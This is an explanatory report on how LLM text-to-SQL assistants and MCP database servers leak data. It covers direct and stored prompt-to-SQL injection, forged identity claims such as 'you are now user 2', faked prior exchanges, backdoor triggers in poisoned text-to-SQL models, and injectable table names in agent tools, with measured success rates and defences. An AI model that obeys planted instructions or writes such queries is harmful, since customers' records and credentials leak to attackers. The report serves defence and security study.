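# Data Exfiltration Through LLM-Connected Databases: SQL Injection, Table Allow-Lists and PII Detection

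## How a language model queries a database

Data exfiltration is the transfer of data out of a system to someone who has no right to it. Developers have recently created a new way for this to happen by connecting large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text, to databases. In a technique called text-to-SQL, the model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most databases accept, and other software runs the query and returns the result. An employee can ask for this quarter's largest customers and get a plain answer without knowing any SQL. If the public can use the model, people outside the company can also send it requests that lead to queries on the company's records.

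Developers now build such assistants into web dashboards, customer-support portals and internal analytics tools, as Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues note in *Words Become SQL* (2025). Snowflake (2026), a cloud data company, counted more than 8,500 customer accounts using CoWork, its plain-language assistant, each week in October 2026, after adding over 2,700 in a single quarter. CoWork, formerly Snowflake Intelligence, relies partly on Snowflake's text-to-SQL service, *Cortex Analyst*, but it also searches documents, so some of those accounts may rarely use text-to-SQL. Liquibase (2026), which sells software for managing database changes, surveyed 426 people in its own user community, and 96.5% reported at least one AI interaction with their production databases, the live ones a business runs on. That category includes reporting and model training as well as AI-generated SQL, and the respondents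 were not a random sample. The survey therefore suggests that AI interaction with production databases is common, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for AI-generated SQL.

### Tables, queries and logins

A relational database keeps its records in tables. Each table has fixed columns, such as a date and an amount, and each row holds one record, for example an order or a customer. The schema describes all the tables and their columns.

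A program reads rows from a database by sending a SELECT query. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example of a table named Orders and the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The matching query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. FROM names the table, WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and COUNT(*) returns the number of those rows instead of the rows themselves. Longer queries join several tables on a shared value, such as a customer number, or nest one query inside another. Other SQL commands change or delete data.

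The survey also defines the task formally. Given a question q and a schema S, the system outputs the query with the highest probability under the model, Q̂ = argmax Pr(Q | q, S), and the output counts as correct if its result matches what the question implies. The definition does not include the user's identity, so two users who ask the same question over the same schema should get the same query, even if only one of them has a right to see the rows. Access rules therefore have to come from outside the translation.

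Databases accept queries only from programs that log in, and each login has permissions that set which tables it may read and which it may change. Visitors to a website rarely have their own database logins. Instead, the application usually uses one shared login, called a service account, for everybody. All queries then reach the database under the same name, so the application's code has to control which orders each visitor sees. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that an account which only needs to read should get read access only to the tables it needs. According to Pedro and colleagues, assistants often have far broader permissions than that.

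### From question to answer

LangChain, a widely used framework for connecting models to other software, shows the pipeline in its simplest form. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) traces it step by step in a test application, a job marketplace with one table of users and one of job postings. For example, a user asks the chatbot for the five highest-paying jobs in London.

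LangChain first builds a prompt, the text that the model receives. It starts from a template that describes the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, a common database system, and gives it good-practice rules, such as fetching only the columns it needs. The template then lists four fields in order: question, query, result, answer. LangChain fills two placeholders at the end of the template, one with the schema, which it reads from the database connection, and the other with the user's question, word for word.

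The model continues this text by writing a query. LangChain stops it there, because it would otherwise fill in the result field with invented rows. LangChain then extracts the query from the model's output and runs it on the database, which returns five rows, from a product manager at 120,000 down to a frontend developer at 80,000. LangChain converts the rows to text, appends them to the same prompt and calls the model again. The model fills in the one remaining field, the answer, with a list of the five jobs, and the application returns that list to the user.

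The developer writes about ten lines of Python for this process. In the test application, the chatbot's database login could read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. The prompt template told the model to use only the tables in the schema, but no code checked that the finished query did so. By the second call to the model, the prompt combines text from the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the database rows into one string.

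### Chains, agents and MCP servers

LangChain calls this arrangement an SQL chain, in which one question leads to one query and one answer. An SQL agent can run several queries in a row, reading each result before it writes the next. Agents suit large databases, where a schema may have more than a thousand columns and the model has to explore it before writing a useful query. OpenAI built an agent for its own staff. Digital Watch's *OpenAI streamlines data analysis with in-house AI agent* describes a system that finds the right tables, runs queries, checks the results and corrects its own errors, and OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* lists engineering, finance and research among the teams that depend on it.

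Text hidden in a database row can make an agent run another query. In a chain, the text can distort the answer but cannot set off another query in that exchange, because the rows reach the model after the only query has run.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP moves the query step out of the application. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) distinguishes the host, which interacts with the user and selects tools, from the server, which sits next to a resource such as a database. A client inside the host links the two. An MCP server advertises its tools to the model, each with a name, a description and typed parameters. Any compatible assistant can call them alongside its other tools, such as those for files or e-mail.

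The quickest design for databases is a single tool, typically with a name like `execute_sql`, whose one parameter is the text of a query. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in published connectors. The tool's type check only confirms that the parameter is a string, so it accepts any SQL query.

### SQL injection and parameterized queries

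SQL injection is much older than language models. It happens when input that the developer meant as data becomes part of a command that the database executes. The usual cause is code that builds a query by joining pieces of text.

Suppose a web page looks up an account balance by name. The code takes the fixed text `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name =` and adds the visitor's name between single quotation marks, which mark the beginning and end of a piece of text in SQL. This works for a visitor called Smith. For O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the text after the O, the database tries to interpret "Brien" as SQL, and the page shows an error. Because the database treats part of the visitor's input as a command, an attacker could change what the query does by carefully choosing the characters after the apostrophe.

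A parameterized query closes this gap. The developer writes the entire command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, as in `WHERE user_name = ?`. The program then sends the name separately, as a value. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database can only compare O'Brien, or any other string, with the user_name column. According to OWASP, the database will then "always distinguish between code and data". Placeholders can stand only for values, a limit that becomes important below. Table and column names are part of the command itself, so OWASP advises taking them from the application's code or mapping the visitor's input onto a list of expected names.

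David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that better defaults and approaches have made the flaw rare in websites.

### Why the cure does not carry over

Parameterization requires a developer to fix the SQL command before the user's input arrives. In text-to-SQL, the model writes the command after the user asks a question, and the question determines which tables the query reads, which columns it returns and under what conditions. SQL placeholders can't stand for tables or columns. A developer could have the model write queries with placeholders and pass the values separately, which would handle names with apostrophes, such as O'Brien, but the model would still choose the tables.

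*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) explains that the model becomes part of the process that creates the query, so a plain-language request can become executable SQL. The request doesn't need to contain any SQL or a stray apostrophe, so a filter for suspicious characters has nothing to detect. The database receives a well-formed query under a legitimate login.

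Prompts lack the separation between commands and data that parameterized queries give SQL. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model obeys text as an instruction although its source has no authority to instruct it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. An SQL engine processes commands and values differently, but a language model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far and has no separate channel for instructions. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterized queries fixed SQL injection. He bases this on how the models work, not on measurements, and it leaves room for partial remedies. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions from the right source, or mark which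 parts of a prompt are data. He accepts that marking can make attacks harder, but still advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Pedro and colleagues reach the same view in their 2025 article.

A prompt injection that produces a query the application's owner did not intend is called a prompt-to-SQL injection, a term from the 2023 study of LangChain. The name accurately describes what happens at the database, but it can mislead readers about the remedy. David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection at all for the same reason.

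One design keeps parameterized queries, the standard defense against SQL injection, by not letting the model write SQL. Bogliolo proposes MCP servers that offer a handful of fixed tools, such as one that summarizes a customer's account, each backed by a parameterized query that a person wrote and reviewed. The model picks a tool and fills in a name or a title. In a test of four small models on seventeen tasks, using a sample film-rental database, this design had a mean accuracy score of 0.939, against 0.666 when the same models wrote raw SQL. Shallow table-by-table lookup tools scored 0.605, so the gain came from how well the tools fitted the tasks. Bogliolo designed both the tools and the benchmark. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably lose less accuracy by writing its own SQL.

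With fixed queries, the model can't answer a question until an engineer has written a tool for it. Bogliolo expects a curated set of tools to handle the large majority of business requests, but that is a rule of thumb the benchmark did not test. Fixed queries also don't determine whether the person asking is allowed to see the customer named in the query. OWASP makes the same point about ordinary web applications, where an attacker can replace one valid value with another that belongs to someone else.

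### A support application and its two attackers

Consider a company that sells goods online and runs a support application on a database with four tables.

| Table | What a row holds | On the allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| customers | name, email address, phone number | no |
| tickets | customer number, subject, text of the message | yes |
| orders | customer number, item, date, amount | yes |
| api_tokens | customer number, secret token | no |

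A token in the last table is a credential that lets anyone who holds it log in to the company's service as that customer's software. The application includes a chatbot that uses text-to-SQL to answer questions from customers and support staff. The chatbot logs in to the database through the same service account as the rest of the application. That account can read all four tables because other pages need them. To keep the chatbot from reading the sensitive tables, the developers have added a table allow-list, which limits the model's queries to tickets and orders.

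Even a table allow-list that works perfectly leaves two gaps. It applies to whole tables, so it does not stop one customer from reading another's orders. People also put phone numbers, passwords and other details in support messages, so a permitted table can hold the kind of data the list was meant to protect.

This application has two potential attackers, one who uses the chat and one who uses the ordinary web forms that store data. Pedro and colleagues considered both routes in their 2023 study. The attacker who uses the chat has an account, types questions to the chatbot and reads its replies, and can rephrase a request as often as the application allows.

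The ticket writer has no access to the chatbot and can only fill in the public contact form. The message is stored in the tickets table until, perhaps days later, a member of staff asks the chatbot to summarize new tickets. The model then reads the attacker's text while answering the staff member. Prompt injection planted in a database record for a model to read later is called stored injection, though many papers call it indirect. The ticket writer never sees the chatbot's reply, so even after getting the model to run the wrong query, they still need a way to get the data out of the company.

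## Prompts that produce harmful SQL

The support application's two attackers, the chat user and the ticket writer, use different routes to make it run a query that the company never intended. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tried both routes on the job marketplace from their 2023 study, on seven language models and on five existing applications. The paper appeared in 2025, but the models date from 2023, so its success rates are out of date. Newer models resist some of these attacks but are still vulnerable to others.

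### Direct injection, step by step

Pedro and colleagues started as an attacker who has only a browser and a chat window and doesn't know the application's code or table names. They first asked the chatbot which tables its database had, how they were related and what columns they held. The prompt contains the schema, and neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex, a similar framework, prevented the model from passing it on. Next they chose a query they wanted the model to write, such as one listing every user's email address, and reworded their request after each reply until the model wrote it.

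Sometimes a direct request is enough to produce harmful SQL. With LangChain's default prompt template, the researchers asked in plain English for the full contents of the users table. The model wrote a SELECT query for every user's name, description, email address and phone number, and LangChain ran it. Other requests led to queries that deleted the table or changed records in it. The template had no rule against any of these requests.

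Developers can add a rule to the prompt template that forbids changing data, and the attacker then has to get the model to disregard it. When Pedro and colleagues tested such a rule, a blunt instruction to ignore it and delete the users table failed, but a longer message telling the model it was a database assistant with permission to run anything succeeded. Their later article describes a refinement in which the attacker's message copies the field labels from the application's template and fills them in, so the prompt seems to contain an earlier exchange where the assistant already ran the forbidden query and reported success. The attacker then repeats the request, and the model tends to stay consistent with the faked exchange.

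The application banned changes to data only in its prompt, and no code checked the model's query before it reached the database. A filter that passes only SELECT statements stops this attack, however the attacker words the request.

### Stored injection, step by step

In the job marketplace, anyone who can post a job can write text that the chatbot will later read. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker submits a job posting with an instruction to the model in its description.
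2. The application saves the description as ordinary text. Parameterized queries don't help here, because the text contains no SQL and saving it does no harm.
3. Another user asks the chatbot for recent jobs, and the model writes a harmless query.
4. The database returns the postings, including the attacker's, and LangChain adds them to the prompt.
5. The model reads the instruction and follows it.

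In the researchers' simplest version of the attack, the planted text imitated a final answer, and the chatbot told the user that there were no job postings. The attacker gets no data this way but can control what the chatbot tells other users.

The researchers exploited an SQL agent's ability to run further queries by planting an instruction to replace a victim's email address with the attacker's. The agent ran an UPDATE statement that changed the address and then a SELECT that answered the user's original question, so the reply looked normal. The attacker could then request a password reset and take over the account.

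### Seven attacks on the job marketplace

Pedro and colleagues ran each of seven attacks 20 times on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with the temperature set to zero. They tested both LangChain's SQL chain and its SQL agent.

| Attack | Route | Rule in the prompt | Success, chain | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete tables | chat | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change records | chat | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Read out the users table | chat | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
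| Get past a ban on changing data | chat | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Get past a ban on reading other users' data | chat | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Manipulate the answer | stored | yes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Make the agent run extra queries | stored | yes | not possible | 1.0 |

The agent resisted answer manipulation in 8 of 20 runs, either leaving out the planted posting or listing it with the others. The researchers also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, whose text-to-SQL code closely resembles LangChain's.

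A score of 1.0 means that a finished prompt worked in all 20 runs. It doesn't show how much effort the prompt took, because the researchers refined the wording before they began counting. The runs were also closer to one test repeated than to 20 separate tests, because randomness was set to zero. The scores therefore show that the attacks were reliable once found, not how likely a new attacker is to succeed on the first try.

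Two of the seven attacks take data directly. One reads out the users table, and the other gets past the ban on reading other users' data. The second is more serious for a company that has tried to protect its customers.

### Why "only return this user's rows" failed

The researchers added an instruction to the prompt template that queries should return results only for the user who was asking. They also changed LangChain to insert the logged-in user's ID number into the prompt. This stopped some attacks, but when an attacker told the chatbot that they were now user 2 and asked for their own email address, it gave them user 2's.

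In a sense the model followed the rule, since it returned data only for the person it identified as the user. But the prompt contained two statements of who the user was, one that LangChain had supplied based on the login and one that the attacker had typed. Both were text in the same prompt, and the model had no reliable way to tell which was authoritative.

Pedro and colleagues expected that tightening the prompt's wording or adding examples of requests to refuse would help, but they knew of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input. An ordinary web application avoids the problem because its code puts the user's ID from the login session into the WHERE condition, where nothing the user types can change it. The researchers' query rewriter, described below, applies the same idea by adding the condition after the model has written the query.

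### Seven models and five applications

The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4, a later version of GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and four open models, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents, but they were vulnerable wherever they worked reliably enough to test. The other five were vulnerable to every attack, with one partial exception. When the attack called for extra queries, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address, but then either revealed the change in their answer or kept repeating the update without ever answering. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complex instructions and saw no sign that the models had detected the attack.

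GPT-4 was the hardest model to manipulate and required more elaborate prompts. In a later article, Pedro and colleagues call this resistance incidental because it depends on the model's behavior and did not stop a determined attacker.

For the test on existing software, the researchers chose five open-source applications from GitHub and installed them in isolated containers. They hired two security analysts, who practiced on the job marketplace and then had up to three hours each per application. An attack could apply in 23 cases, counting each application once for every model it could use, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of them.

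The researchers also tested whether a program could do the analysts' work. They began with 361 prompts written against the job marketplace, 75 of which had worked. They kept the failed prompts that closely resembled successful ones, enlarged the whole set by having a model reword it, and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write new attacks. With up to 40 attempts per case, the trained model succeeded in 11 of the 23 cases. It succeeded in 9 of the 11 cases that used GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 that used GPT-4.

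Two applications prevented some of the attacks by design. Dataherald's code blocked any query that would change data, so neither the direct write attack nor the planted email change could work. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so planted text could not trigger another. Both limits worked regardless of the prompt's wording or the model used.

These tests provide less evidence about data theft than the totals suggest. None of the five applications had a prompt rule about whose data a user could read, so the analysts could not test whether such a rule can be bypassed. Their 22 successes were unauthorized changes to data and manipulated answers. The sample was also small and informal. Two of the five applications came from the same repository, and the least popular had 66 stars on GitHub.

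### Has attack success fallen since 2023?

Simple direct attacks work much less often on strong models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues in April 2026 and had no success against the newer models in their set. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably. They did not try to improve the prompts, however, so their result does not show whether new wording would succeed.

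The main experiment tested the same weakness with web requests instead of SQL. A chatbot for concert tickets had one tool, which fetched any web address, and the attacker tried to make it fetch internal administration pages. The experiment ran four direct attacks ten times each on seven models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time, while Llama 3.3, an older open model, complied every time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview revealed user records in 7 of 10 runs and carried out an unauthorized deletion in all 10. The ten runs were in one conversation, so they were not independent. Claude's refusals grew shorter and firmer as the attacker repeated the request.

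The researchers then put a list of permitted addresses into the prompt and told the models to refuse all others. This blocked every direct attack on all seven models. For the stored attack, they planted a concert review that falsely announced an extension to the list. The attack failed on six models but succeeded on Llama 3.3 in all 10 runs, up from 6 of 10 without the list. On GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the list cut the attack's success from 5 of 10 runs to none. Developers therefore can't assume that a rule that protects one model will protect another, or even that it won't make the other more vulnerable.

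Stored attacks still succeed against much newer models than Pedro and colleagues had. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models inside DB-GPT, an open-source framework for data analysis. They also tested two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, with their default access controls. Three of their attacks relate directly to the weaknesses described above. In the first, an outsider plants SQL in a table cell or column comment, and the agent includes it in its next query. In the second, the planted text contains a false claim about the user's access rights, much like the claim to be user 2. In the third, a user makes many innocent requests until the agent stops following the security rules at the start of the prompt, then asks for something forbidden.

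| System | Planted SQL | Forged access rights | Long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 0% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 4% | 28% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 24% | 44% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BigQuery agent | 24% | 0% | 24% |

Each percentage comes from 25 attempts, so one success changes it by four points. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it had any unauthorized effect, even within a single reply, so the figures do not measure how often data was stolen. They fixed the attack texts in advance and did not revise those that failed. An attacker who kept adjusting the wording, as Pedro and colleagues did, would probably do better.

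Databricks blocked all three attacks and often cited the policy it had to follow when it refused a request. Wang and colleagues infer that an agent should keep its security rules in view throughout a session. But they could only observe the service from outside, so they couldn't separate the effect of its instructions from that of its access controls or choice of model.

Access controls give limited protection against a stored attack, because the model acts with the privileges of the user whose question leads it to the planted text. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an SQL agent could see a private table of employee records only when a user with the right privileges was asking. An attacker without those privileges couldn't reach the table through the chat, so the attacker planted text in a public table. When a privileged user later asked a harmless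 question that made the agent read that text, the agent fetched the employees' social security numbers and passed them to another agent that could send email. The database allowed the query because the user had access to the private table.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 tests on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only when the correct data reached the attacker's address. At least one attack succeeded against every model except Claude Sonnet 4, and some of the successful attacks assumed no knowledge of the schema. One success in 3,000 would be enough to count a model as vulnerable, so this finding shows which models can be attacked successfully but not how often attacks succeed.

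Studies of other kinds of agents have found similar results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of stored and other indirect injections across 40 general tasks, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a model, or 15.4% by a rule-based check. Security-related tasks were not consistently safer than the rest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that every model it tested became significantly less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

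The 2023 prompts therefore succeed less often than they did, and direct requests to the strongest models may now almost never succeed. The size of the drop is unknown because no study has repeated the original seven attacks with equal effort on current models. Stored attacks remain a practical threat. Success rates of 24% to 48% for planted SQL would be unacceptable in a system holding customer records, since an attacker can plant many texts and needs only one to work.

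### A second model that inspects the results

Pedro and colleagues proposed a guard against stored attacks. Before the chatbot's main model reads the rows returned by the database, the application passes them to a second model that only checks for planted instructions. The second model outputs true or false, and if it detects an attack, the application stops and shows an error message. The guard has no access to the database, so an attacker who fools it gains no new way to run queries.

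They built three versions of the guard and tested them on 60 malicious prompts that their analysts had written for stored attacks. The first version received only the query results, the second also received the user's question, and the third received both and had to write out its reasoning before deciding.

| What the guard received or did | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
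| Results only | 55% | 98% |
| Results and question | 88% | 95% |
| Results, question and written thoughts | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff, an existing detector, for comparison | 78% | 80% |

They chose the last version, running on GPT-3.5. To speed it up, they first ran a small classifier trained to spot prompt injections and called GPT-3.5 only when the classifier found nothing, which cut the running time by 56%. They then had a model write variations of the analysts' prompts, enlarging the set to 1,120. The guard detected all but five of these (99.55%) and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results.

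Those high figures come from an easy test. The researchers used the analysts' prompts to pick the best of several guards, then tested it largely on rewordings of such prompts. Most of the 1,120 test prompts were machine-made variations, so they contained far fewer distinct attack ideas. A guard that recognizes one prompt will usually recognize its rewordings. The test shows that rewording a known attack doesn't get it past the guard, but it doesn't measure how the guard handles unfamiliar attacks.

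The analysts also never adapted their prompts to the guard, having written them to manipulate chatbots without one. A real attacker could write text aimed at both models, since the guard also reads the attacker's words and is itself open to prompt injection. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks might get around it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* gives a reason to expect this, as it found that resistance drops as attackers improve, although it did not test this guard. The ticket writer in the support application would be at some disadvantage because they never see whether the guard raised an alarm, but they could practice on a copy, since the researchers published their code.

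The false-alarm result is also weaker than it looks. Zero alarms in 150 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, or up to about 20 wrongly blocked answers a day at 1,000 queries. GPT-4 also wrote the harmless results, and real support tickets are harder to judge because customers often give instructions. Someone who writes "please ignore my last message and cancel the order" is talking to the staff, and the guard has to recognize that the sentence isn't meant for the model.

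Even a perfect guard would cover only part of the problem. It inspects what the database returns, so it doesn't stop a chat user who asks directly for other people's data. In the researchers' tests, a filter allowing only SELECT statements already stopped the planted email change, though the guard was their only defense that caught answer manipulation. The guard may be most useful against planted text that triggers a further SELECT, which a read-only filter lets through.

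### Text-to-SQL models with a backdoor

The attacks so far feed misleading text to a model that has not been tampered with, but an attacker can also tamper with the model itself. Many developers download a text-to-SQL model from a public site such as Hugging Face because training their own is expensive. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if the uploader has put a backdoor in the model, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

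The attacker fine-tunes a clean model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Most of the examples pair an ordinary question with the correct query. In a small share, the attacker adds a trigger to the question and damages the query. The triggers are hard to notice: a doubled question mark at the end, a colon in place of the question mark, or a common computer command as the first word. The model learns to write correct SQL for normal questions and damaged SQL whenever the trigger appears.

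The backdoors do four kinds of damage. One turns the query's WHERE condition into a comment, which the database ignores, and another adds an alternative condition that is always true. Both make the query return every row in the table. A third makes the database pause for a long time, and the fourth adds a second command that deletes a table. In the support application, a customer's question about their own orders would normally produce a query restricted to their customer number. With either of the first two backdoors, a doubled question mark would make the query return everybody's orders. An attacker who knew the trigger could use it deliberately, and an impatient customer could set it off by accident.

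Lin and colleagues trained more than 50 poisoned models on Spider, a standard set of 7,000 training examples. At their default poisoning rate of 4.47%, or roughly 310 added examples, the best attack on T5-Base, a small Google model, produced a working harmful query for 85.81% of the questions that contained a trigger. On ordinary questions, the poisoned model's accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 61.5% for a clean model. The attack also worked on databases that the model had not seen in training, succeeding up to 84.76% of the time.

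The attack also worked with far fewer poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.44%, or about 31 examples, it succeeded 79.41% of the time, although accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 56.3%. A careful comparison with a clean copy of the model might reveal that drop, but someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have one. At 0.24% the attack succeeded 61.33% of the time, and at 0.11%, or about eight examples, it failed completely. An earlier attack of this kind, *TrojanSQL*, reached success rates of up to 99%, but according to Lin and colleagues it typically required poisoning half of the training data.

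The models in this study were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the researchers made all the poisoned ones themselves. They report no case of a backdoored text-to-SQL model in public use. The risk is mainly to developers who download a specialized model from an unknown source or fine-tune one on data they haven't checked.

Most of the defenses that Lin and colleagues tried did poorly, though some of the tests were weak:

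- **Checking the SQL with existing tools.** Every damaged query passed SQLFluff and SQLLint. These tools look mainly for errors of style and syntax, and in the researchers' example SQLFluff's only complaint was about a line break.
- **Looking for triggers in the question.** A detector called ONION flagged 46% of the questions with a command word and 26% of those with a doubled question mark. It flagged none of those with a colon, and 8% of the clean questions.
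- **Retraining on clean data.** The researchers set aside a fifth of the training examples and fine-tuned the poisoned models on them again. Success rose from 75.1% to 77.1% for one backdoor and fell from 80.3% to 77.6% for another.
- **Rewording the question.** The attack still succeeded up to 91% of the time, but the researchers added the trigger after rewording. An application that reworded each incoming question would probably delete an odd colon or question mark, and they didn't test that.

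A later version of *VisPoison* (2024), a study of backdoors in models that turn questions into charts, found the artificial triggers of Lin and colleagues easier to counteract than its own.

Lin and colleagues recommend choosing models and training data carefully and using a filter that flags suspicious patterns in the finished query, such as comment markers, always-true conditions and commands that delete tables. Comment markers are easy to find, but always-true conditions are harder because an attacker can write them in endless ways. The researchers built two disguised versions, which still succeeded in 52% and 59% of tests.

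A read-only login would stop the command that deletes a table, and a time limit would cut off the long pause. Neither would stop a query whose only fault is a missing WHERE condition. Such a query reads only the table the user asked about, so it also passes a table allow-list. To stop it, the application or the database has to limit which rows each user can see.

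## SQL injection in the tools around the model

An SQL agent usually looks up a database's structure before it writes a query, using small tools such as one that lists the tables and another that describes a table's columns. Programmers write the SQL inside these tools in advance and leave gaps for details such as a table's name, which the model supplies on each call. If a tool's code inserts these details by joining strings, an attacker can use the gaps for SQL injection, even if every query the model writes itself is harmless.

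The same risk applies to the fixed tools that Bogliolo recommends in place of free SQL. Bogliolo argues that with these tools, planted text can steer the model to the wrong tool but can't rewrite the query inside it. This is true only if the tool's code keeps the model's input out of the SQL command.

Developers can easily overlook this risk because the input comes from the model and not directly from a stranger. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) showed how little protection the model adds. They wrote a complete tool call in the format that the agent software recognizes, then asked the model to repeat it word for word. The software treated the repeated text as a real call and ran it with the inputs they had chosen. They reproduced this on six agent frameworks.

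### Why names are the usual gap

Placeholders can stand only for values, so the gap is usually an identifier, the name of a database, table or column. Suppose the support application has a tool that lists tickets in an order the user chooses, by date or by customer number. The column name has to follow ORDER BY in the query. If the developer puts a placeholder there, the database treats "date" as text and doesn't sort the tickets by date. Quoting the name like a text value fails in the same way. *SeQLean* (2026), a paper on verifying SQL queries with a proof checker, points out that this changes the query even when the input is harmless.

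The developer then finds that the safe method breaks the feature, while concatenating the name into the query works. The names also look harmless because honest users only choose from a few of them.

| Part of the query | Example | Safe way to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | a customer's name | placeholder |
| Identifier | a table, column or database name | fixed list, or the driver's quoting function |
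| Keyword | ascending or descending order | fixed list |

OWASP recommends a fixed list. In the ticket tool, the code would replace "date" with `created_at` and reject any choice not on the list, so the user's text would never enter the query. If a database has too many tables to list by hand, the tool can compare the input with the tables the user is allowed to see and accept only an exact match.

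The alternative is to use the database driver, the library that connects a program to the database. Many drivers have a function that encloses an identifier in the marks the database reserves for names and neutralizes any such marks inside it, so the database can read the input only as a single name. The marks differ between systems (double quotation marks in PostgreSQL, backticks in MySQL), so it is better to use the driver's function than to write a new one.

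Quoting a table name doesn't check whether the user may see the table. A correctly quoted `api_tokens` still refers to the table of customers' secret tokens, so a fixed list of allowed tables is the stronger choice where it is practical.

### A table name in AnythingLLM

AnythingLLM, an open-source application with about 56,000 GitHub stars, includes an SQL agent with a tool that describes a table's columns. The model supplies the database and table names. According to Srivastava's *I Found a SQL Injection in an AI Agent*, the code checked the database against a list of configured connections, but its MySQL, PostgreSQL and Microsoft SQL Server connectors inserted the table name into the query without checking it. In a test on invented records, Srivastava sent a chat message containing a specially written table name. The tool returned social security and credit card numbers from a different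 table, and the model formatted them neatly in its reply.

Only the MySQL connector needed to use the table name as an identifier. The other two looked the table up in the database's catalog, where its name is an ordinary value in a WHERE condition, so a placeholder would have worked. Srivastava suspects that the developers trusted the name because the model had produced it.

Srivastava reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and the maintainers fixed it. It was added to the public catalog of software flaws on March 13 as CVE-2026-32628, with a severity of 7.7 out of 10. The maintainers had adjusted Srivastava's original score because an attack requires a connected database, a model that will pass on the malicious name and, on multi-user installations, an account.

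The injection matters less because the same agent had a second tool that ran any SQL the model wrote. The rule that this tool should only read data appeared in its description but not in its code. An attacker who could get a malicious table name past the model could probably have used that tool instead. The injection would matter more in a system where the developers had restricted the query tool but left the schema tool alone because it seemed harmless.

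### Akamai's three database servers

Akamai, a cloud and security company, used an automated, AI-supported tool to review how about 300 official MCP servers communicate with the systems behind them. It found flaws in the servers for the databases Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways* dates Akamai's publication to May 13, 2026. Akamai doesn't say how many of the 300 servers connect to a database, so its findings don't show how common such flaws are.

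**Apache Doris** is a database for analyzing large amounts of data. Its MCP server verified each user's login, assigned the user a clearance level and checked queries before running them. But the tool for running queries also accepted a database name, which the server placed in front of the query without checking it. The validator looked only at the first part of the combined text. An attacker with access to a connected client could therefore put SQL commands in the database name and have the server run them.

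Akamai reported the flaw to the Apache project on November 27, 2025, and Apache issued a patch on December 30. Apache published its notice, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), on April 17, 2026. The notice rates the flaw as moderate and lists every version from 0.1.0 up to, but not including, 0.6.1 as affected.

*CVE-2025-66336* (Kirs, 2026) announced another injection flaw in the same server on June 22. The server also inserted a database name into a query for metadata, such as table names, and ran that query without passing on the caller's permissions. Apache warns that an attacker could read metadata outside the intended database, and could do so without logging in if the operator had turned authentication off. It rates the flaw as important, and version 0.6.1 fixes it too.

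**Apache Pinot** is a database for constantly changing data, such as user activity. StarTree's MCP server for Pinot has a tool that runs whole SQL queries, so an attacker didn't need to inject SQL. The main flaw was that the server required no login. When an operator turned on HTTP access, the server accepted connections on all of the machine's network addresses, and it checked only that a query began with SELECT. Anyone who could reach the server could read any table. Akamai says this could lead to a full takeover of the database, but the steps it describes only read data.

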